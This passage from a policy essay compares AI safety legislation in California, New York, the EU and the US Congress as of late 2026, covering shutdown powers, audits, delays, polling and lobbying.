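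In September 2026 Newsom convened four experts to recommend changes, and he published their proposals in November. The experts said the state should set minimum safety standards and limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would need independent testing throughout training and use. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

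The governor's announcement also describes SB 813, on private verifiers, and AB 1405, on registering auditors, as recently signed into law.

Newsom also wants the power to order an immediate shutdown when a model poses an imminent catastrophic threat. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. A CSIS analysis that runs to June had found that shutdown duties had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained one. A few months of cyberattacks by AI agents then revived the idea.

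A weak first law in California didn't prevent a push for a stronger one. Newsom has asked the legislature, which returns on 7 December, to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a much stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early version also required outside audits, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped.

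Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the fines by 90%, and brought most of the remaining duties into line with SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and asks for more detailed safety frameworks than California does.

Matching another state's law saves developers from preparing two sets of documents, but states can match at any level of strictness, and New York moved to California's. The paperwork saved can't be large for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The change removed the ban on release, which was the only part of New York's act that could have stopped a dangerous model.

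### Europe's two retreats

The European Union had a similar dispute in 2023. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially with no penalties. They wanted to protect European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied for lighter rules.

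The compromise that December gave developers of most general-purpose models light documentation duties and imposed safety duties only for models above a compute threshold. Mistral's models were below that threshold at the time. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that the company had asked for special treatment as an independent European alternative to American firms.

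The AI Act also eases the burden on small companies. They can submit simpler documentation for high-risk systems, and their maximum fines are lower. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but a small company can be fined only up to the lower of the two. For a start-up with €10 million in revenue, this reduces the maximum fine from €15 million to €300,000.

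The second retreat was the Digital Omnibus of 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The safety duties for the most advanced general-purpose models stayed in force.

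The Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers its whole package of changes to digital law, so the saving from this delay alone is unclear. More than 100 civil-society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their complaint has substance, because people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the Act's checks on data quality and human oversight. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment program that went on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but may now never have to.

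Postponing a rule is also risky because it gives opponents more time to repeal it, as Colorado shows. In 2025 the state postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI until June 2026. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

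### Which compromise preserves the most safety?

These legislatures settled their conflicts by exempting some developers, grading duties by size, starting with disclosure, postponing duties, or leaving the standards to experts. To compare how much protection each method preserves, suppose that a rule applied in full to everyone would prevent $1 billion of harm a year for five years, and that 80% of this harm would come from large developers' models.

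| Method | Example | Assumption | Harm prevented in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full rule for all) | | | $5 billion |
| Grade duties by size | FRONTIER Act | A cheap test prevents half the harm from small developers | $4.5 billion |
| Exempt small developers | Anthropic's framework | Their models go unchecked | $4 billion |
| Postpone | Digital Omnibus | 16 months' delay | $3.7 billion |
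| Begin with disclosure | SB 53 | Disclosure prevents a quarter of the harm, and the full rule follows after two years | $3.5 billion |
| Leave standards to experts | EU technical standards | The rule has no effect until the standards arrive, after two years | $3 billion |

Grading duties by size does best here, and it beats an exemption as long as the cheap test prevents some harm. The other rankings could change. If experts finished their standards in six months, they would preserve $4.5 billion. If disclosure never led to anything stronger, it would prevent only $1.25 billion of harm.

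The order also depends on when the harm would occur. If most of it would come in the fifth year, postponing the rule or starting with disclosure would add little harm, provided the full rule is in force by then. A permanent exemption for small developers would become more harmful over time, because cheaper training will let them build more dangerous models. Starting with disclosure is therefore reasonable if the law sets a date when stricter duties start automatically. SB 53 has no such date, so California's legislature must vote again for every change.

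### What the public says it wants

Many campaigners for AI rules say that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cited this figure after the November elections and said it included almost 80% of Republicans. He didn't name the poll, but the figures match one that Gallup conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in April and May 2025. In that survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules.

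Gallup's result is good evidence that most Americans accept some delay in return for safety. The poll predates the attacks of 2026, so the result was not a reaction to them. But Gallup didn't ask about a particular rule or specify how much people would have to give up, and its question combined safety with data security, which people may want for other reasons. Someone could agree with the question and still oppose mandatory audits or a ban on publishing weights.

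Poll results on a particular bill depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the summer of 2024, polls for the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, found that 59% to 70% of Californians favoured SB 1047. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The poll's question emphasised fines on start-ups and orders from bureaucrats. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they were mainly reacting to the descriptions.

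Election results are no clearer a guide to policy. In one exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll does not distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about biological weapons.

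A better test would ask people to choose between complete policies, with the cost, the reduction in risk and the effect on small developers shown for each. Researchers could vary these features at random and estimate how much safety people would give up to keep models open. No published experiment appears to have done this for frontier AI rules, so there is little evidence that the public prefers one instrument to another.

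### Who wrote the rules

The EU's code of practice was drafted in an unusually open way. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024, including companies, academics and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the work and published three drafts for comment before the final version of July 2025. But model developers also had separate workshops with these experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Some separate meetings made sense, because developers know things about their models that nobody else can supply. The drafters could have reduced the suspicion by publishing full minutes.

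California consulted fewer people. Bommasani and colleagues invited public comments on their draft, but three academics led the work, and a panel of four advised Newsom in 2026. Several people involved have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who also helped write Carnegie's November report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of that report's advisers, has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another of its writers, has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Nothing suggests that the prospect of these jobs affected their advice. But company staff, regulators and independent experts come from the same small group of specialists, and they may come to share assumptions that the public doesn't.

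Evidence on lobbying mostly shows what companies asked for, and it is harder to prove that they got it because they asked. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents published in *Time* (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The final Act largely matched that position. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 15 of whom said companies influence policy by setting the agenda. These are informed opinions, but they don't measure how much any law changed.

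Companies also spend money on elections. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group that supports stronger rules. This spending does not always work, and voters elected Wiener to Congress in November.

A company's lobbying may also contradict what its leaders say in public. According to Common Dreams, Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed Amodei's November essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its own weak October draft. He proposed testing this by writing a bill that contains what the essay asks for and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

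Ordinary citizens have had much less influence. In 2023 Britain's People's Panel on AI, 11 people recruited to reflect the population, followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. They called for a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens in decisions about it. In 2024 Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss the EU's approach to AI. Members of both panels learned about AI before giving their views, which a telephone poll doesn't allow. But neither panel chose between instruments such as audits and taxes, and no legislature had to act on their advice.

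### Should experts or voters decide?

The case for delegating decisions to experts is that they know more and can act faster. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a test of an AI system's biological weapons skills works. Such a test may also be out of date within a year, and an agency can replace it without waiting for a new law. Voters seem to accept part of this argument. In the Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

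Expertise helps less when the science is missing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so official approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. An expert body would have to be free to say that it doesn't know, and the law would have to state what happens in that case.

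The argument for letting the public decide is that most of these conflicts aren't technical. An expert can estimate that a restriction on open models would avoid ten deaths a year and cost researchers $2 billion, but expertise can't settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, or whether it would still be acceptable if the cost fell on poorer countries. The people who bear the risk and the cost have the best claim to decide. They are also more likely to accept a burdensome rule if they had a say in it, which makes the rule harder to repeal.

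As with compute thresholds, a legislature can decide how much risk is tolerable, who pays and which freedoms to protect, and leave the choice of tests to specialists. SB 53 does neither, because it lets each developer set its own limit on risk. Newsom's November proposals would have the state set that limit. Citizens' assemblies could advise legislators on the trade-offs before they vote, and would cost very little compared with the sums at stake.

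### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

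Trump's veto is the main obstacle. He told reporters after the election that he would probably get along with the Democrats, but added, "I have the power of the veto" (Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). CSIS notes that even in response to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, his administration went no further than a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

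The largest dispute within Congress is over state laws. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in force. Keeping California's and New York's laws would provide evidence on what works, but developers would still face several sets of rules.

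An economist at CCIA, a technology industry trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws with a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The industry has little support for a complete override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

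Democrats also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. The party's proposals range from Trahan's audits to a ban on superintelligence. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to her changes, and without him it would be harder to win the Republican support the bill needs.

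Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and shutdown powers, might win enough support from both parties to survive a veto. He thinks leaders could attach other measures to defence or spending bills, which presidents are reluctant to reject. He wants Congress to go much further and slow the development of the most capable models, but thinks that would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face.
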